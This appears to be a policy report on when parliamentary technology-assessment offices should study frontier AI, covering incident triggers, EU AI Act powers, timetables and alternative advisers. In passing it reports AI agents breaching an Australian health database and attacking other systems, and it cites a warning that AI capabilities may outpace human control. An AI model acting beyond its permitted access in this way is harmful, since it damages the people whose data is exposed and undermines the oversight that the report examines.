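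All of this depends on prompt disclosure. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so the incident could not have triggered a study before then. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that in October Singapore and other countries asked the major AI companies for full and immediate transparency, after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database. A parliamentary office cannot expect companies to volunteer such details if ministers have to ask for them.

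The Business committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also promised to pass a cyber security bill that covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. POST could establish now whether the bill would require a developer to report an attack by its own AI agents, or would require only the victim to report it.

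A broad trigger could overwhelm a small office. At least five events between July and November 2026 could have prompted an assessment: incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the Australian breach, and an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that, according to the prime minister, appeared to have involved AI tools. At that rate of about one a month, an office that began a ten-week study after each event would have two or three running on average. TAB finished only 14 studies on all subjects in 2024 and 2025. Writing a one-week note on each event would take about a quarter of one adviser's time. A sensible trigger would therefore start a note, and the committee would decide after reading it whether to order a longer study.

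### Assessing training

An office can observe very little while a developer is training a model, so the most useful study would cover what the state can find out and what it can stop. A committee should have this study before the next large training run but cannot know when that will be, so it should order the study now and have the office revise it every year and whenever the law changes. A separate study for each training run would be wasteful, because developers may have several under way and the office would learn almost nothing new about any of them.

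*Guardrails for growth* gives British members a ready-made outline for an assessment. It identifies ten gaps, including missing statutory powers to obtain access to models, insufficient controls on training and internal deployment, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes recommendations to the government on each gap. Proposals like these need to be costed and compared with other countries' laws before members vote on a bill. POST could begin that work before the government publishes a bill, without having to repeat what the committee has done.

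German members would get a different account, because the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and examine a model directly, if necessary through its source code. It can restrict a model's availability in Europe, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computation threshold, which they may know before training ends. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk.

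The Bundestag could use these steps as triggers. For example, its research committee might agree that TAB will write a note within a week of a qualified alert or an order restricting a model. The committee would first have to arrange to hear about alerts, since the Commission does not have to send its documents to national parliaments. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so lawyers can dispute how far the Commission's powers extend to a model still in training. TAB could examine that dispute without access to test results.

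### Assessing deployment

An office learns more by returning to a subject than by studying it once, because new evidence keeps arriving after deployment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Nobody could have measured either harm during training, because both depend on how prisons and employers use the AI's output.

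Fixed intervals suit this kind of evidence. Austria's parliament commissioned a monitoring report on AI from the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) records that parliament received it in November 2024. The institute flagged modified malicious code and personalised fraud with generative AI, two dangers that later became much more familiar. A yearly report would probably be enough for most uses of AI, with short notes in between when a trigger requires them.

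Parliament needs advice on large public contracts earlier, while departments can still negotiate the terms. It could require departments to give notice of AI contracts above a certain value. A standard list of questions would be enough for most of these, and the assessment office could reserve rapid studies for the few covering systems that decide people's benefits or medical treatment.

A committee can also start by writing to a regulator, which takes very little work. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026) is dated 25 June, and the committee published it on 14 July. A vague reply to such a letter may be a reason to order a study.

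| Stage | Assessment | When to commission it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The state's powers of access and control | Now, with yearly revisions | The Business committee identifies the gaps; the timing is an inference |
| Training and internal deployment | One-week note on an incident or a withheld model, followed if necessary by a rapid study | After an agreed trigger | The Business committee and the prime minister want incidents reported; using the reports as triggers is an inference |
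| Deployment by the state | Standard questions, or a rapid study of a large contract | Before signature | Inference from Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions |
| Deployment in general | Monitoring report | Every year | Austria's report and TAB's radar are precedents; the interval is an inference |
| Deployment under a new law | Rapid study with a later update | Backwards from the law's starting date | Inference from the offices' record on earlier technologies |

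### A timetable for December 2027

The duties that begin on 2 December 2027 apply to AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment and public benefits. The Bundestag cannot change these duties by itself, but it can set funding for the German supervisory authorities and push ministries to prepare their own systems. It normally passes the federal budget in late November, so members would need advice by early October.

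| Date | Ten-week study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | The committee orders it | The committee orders it |
| 15 February 2027 | TAB delivers it, and a hearing can follow | TAB is still gathering evidence |
| 9 September 2027 | TAB begins a four-week update | No result yet |
| 7 October 2027 | Members receive the update | No result yet |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties begin | A year of work remains |
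| December 2028 | A further update is possible | TAB delivers it |

Ordering the ten-week study in December 2026 rather than the following summer would protect the committee against delay. If nothing went wrong, a study ordered by 29 July 2027 would reach members by 7 October. But TAB's fusion study ran about eight months over schedule. With the same delay, a study ordered in December 2026 would arrive in mid-October 2027, about seven weeks before the duties begin, while one ordered at the end of July would arrive in June 2028. More will be known by the summer about how companies are preparing, but the autumn update would keep the earlier study's evidence current.

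The two-year study could still be valuable if it addressed a different question. By December 2028, TAB could report on a year's experience with the duties, including how many companies had complied and whether rejected job applicants had obtained any redress. A committee that wants this should commission the study to inform a later revision of the law, not its introduction.

An early election could disrupt either plan. In 2025, TAB's rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September, more than six months after the election of 23 February. According to TAB, they dealt first with its infrastructure reports and then with a series of finished studies awaiting acceptance.

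Suppose a similar gap kept the rapporteurs from meeting until 1 September 2027. If the old committee had already ordered the ten-week study, TAB could write it during the gap, and the rapporteurs could accept it in September. Otherwise, TAB could deliver it on 10 November at the earliest, about three weeks before the duties begin and after most of the work on the budget. The queue of finished studies might delay the study further. Before a parliament dissolves, its committee could authorise TAB to publish updates of existing AI studies without new approval. This is also an inference, and every parliamentary group would have to agree.

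### Other advisers

A government testing institute such as AISI has the technical staff and the access to models that TA offices lack. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this was highly uncertain. The next day he read from the letter to the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question him (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Members had AISI's judgement within a day, but only because the prime minister chose to publish it.

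Members had less success when they approached AISI themselves. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business committee, complained on 7 September that AISI had not confirmed a meeting request for almost two months and had then offered a date in a parliamentary recess (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI did give evidence in October. But it is not a regulator, and developers can choose whether to give it their models before release.

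Select committees can question developers in public, and the Business committee showed that they can report quickly. The Australian Senate's select committee on adopting AI took longer. It was set up in March 2024 and reported that November, after six public hearings, so it took about as long as POST takes from a question to a POSTnote. Governments can also be slow to respond. The British government had two months to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but it still hadn't responded by 17 November, three days after the deadline.

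Expert panels are cheaper. Canada has a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. A panel can tell legislators within days what specialists think of a new model. But panelists usually have other jobs, and the people who know most about frontier models often work for the developers or hope to. A legislature that relies on a panel should publish the panelists' interests and have its own staff write up the advice.

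In the United States, Transformer reports that GAO's technology unit has grown from 49 staff in 2019 to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. The unit has no statute of its own. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would make it a permanent part of GAO and give it $13.4 million a year for ten years, after which Congress would decide whether to renew its authorisation. The commission was still looking for sponsors. Under the bill, the unit could give classified briefings, which would help with secret test results. It would also have to scan for new developments and tell members at the start of each Congress which technologies it could analyse. A list every two years would be far too slow for frontier AI unless specified events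 could also trigger assessments between lists.

A second draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. Any member could request an assessment, and federal agencies would have to disclose information to the adviser unless the law prohibited it. Neither draft gives Congress's advisers a right to information from AI developers, so they could learn about an unreleased model only if the developer had told an agency or chose to tell them. The adviser would also hold monthly briefings to which technology industry leaders would contribute, which could give the companies another way to present their views.

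OTA has defenders in both parties. MeriTalk reports that senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis made an earlier attempt to revive it, and that similar bills in 2019 never got out of committee. OTA's budget when it closed would be about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has long argued for rebuilding it, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Congress could strengthen GAO's unit much sooner and for far less, though a unit inside an audit body may always have to compete with audits for attention.

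### The case against small offices

POST has eight research staff and cannot test a model or summon a witness. The British government's latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Parliament could rely on AISI for test results and spend its own small sum on specialists for the committees, who can use the committees' powers. An office that tried to cover every new model would mostly summarise other people's tests after they had stopped being news. Members might also take its silence about a danger as reassurance.

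This is a good argument against asking POST or TAB to track models, but a weaker one for doing without these offices, because the better-equipped advisers have interests of their own. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, according to Transformer. Some of that lobbying concerned other subjects, but the total is more than three times what the Tech FUTURES draft would provide each year for GAO's whole unit. Kosar wants legislators to have a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

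People also move between government and developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister and the chair of ARIA, took a role at Anthropic that became public on 2 September 2026. Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest with his post at ARIA, which funds AI research. McDonald replied that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including that he would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford decided on 6 September to step down as chair, writing that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. Nothing in the correspondence suggests that he misused his position, but members who want advice on Anthropic have reason to look for people who work for neither the government nor the company.

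Narayan's statement of 7 September shows what such an adviser could add. He told members that good practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, and that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. An adviser without access to a model could still have pointed out that good practice was therefore mainly the responsibility of those running the agents, and asked whether any law required them to follow it.

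Independence helps an adviser less in assessing training than in assessing deployment. Even if she works for neither the government nor a developer, she depends on them for nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model, and may be able to do little more than tell members which claims she could not check. After deployment, she can talk to caseworkers, patients and the companies' customers, and compare their experience with what the developer promised. POST's researchers could do this for a few subjects a year if committees told them early which ones mattered.
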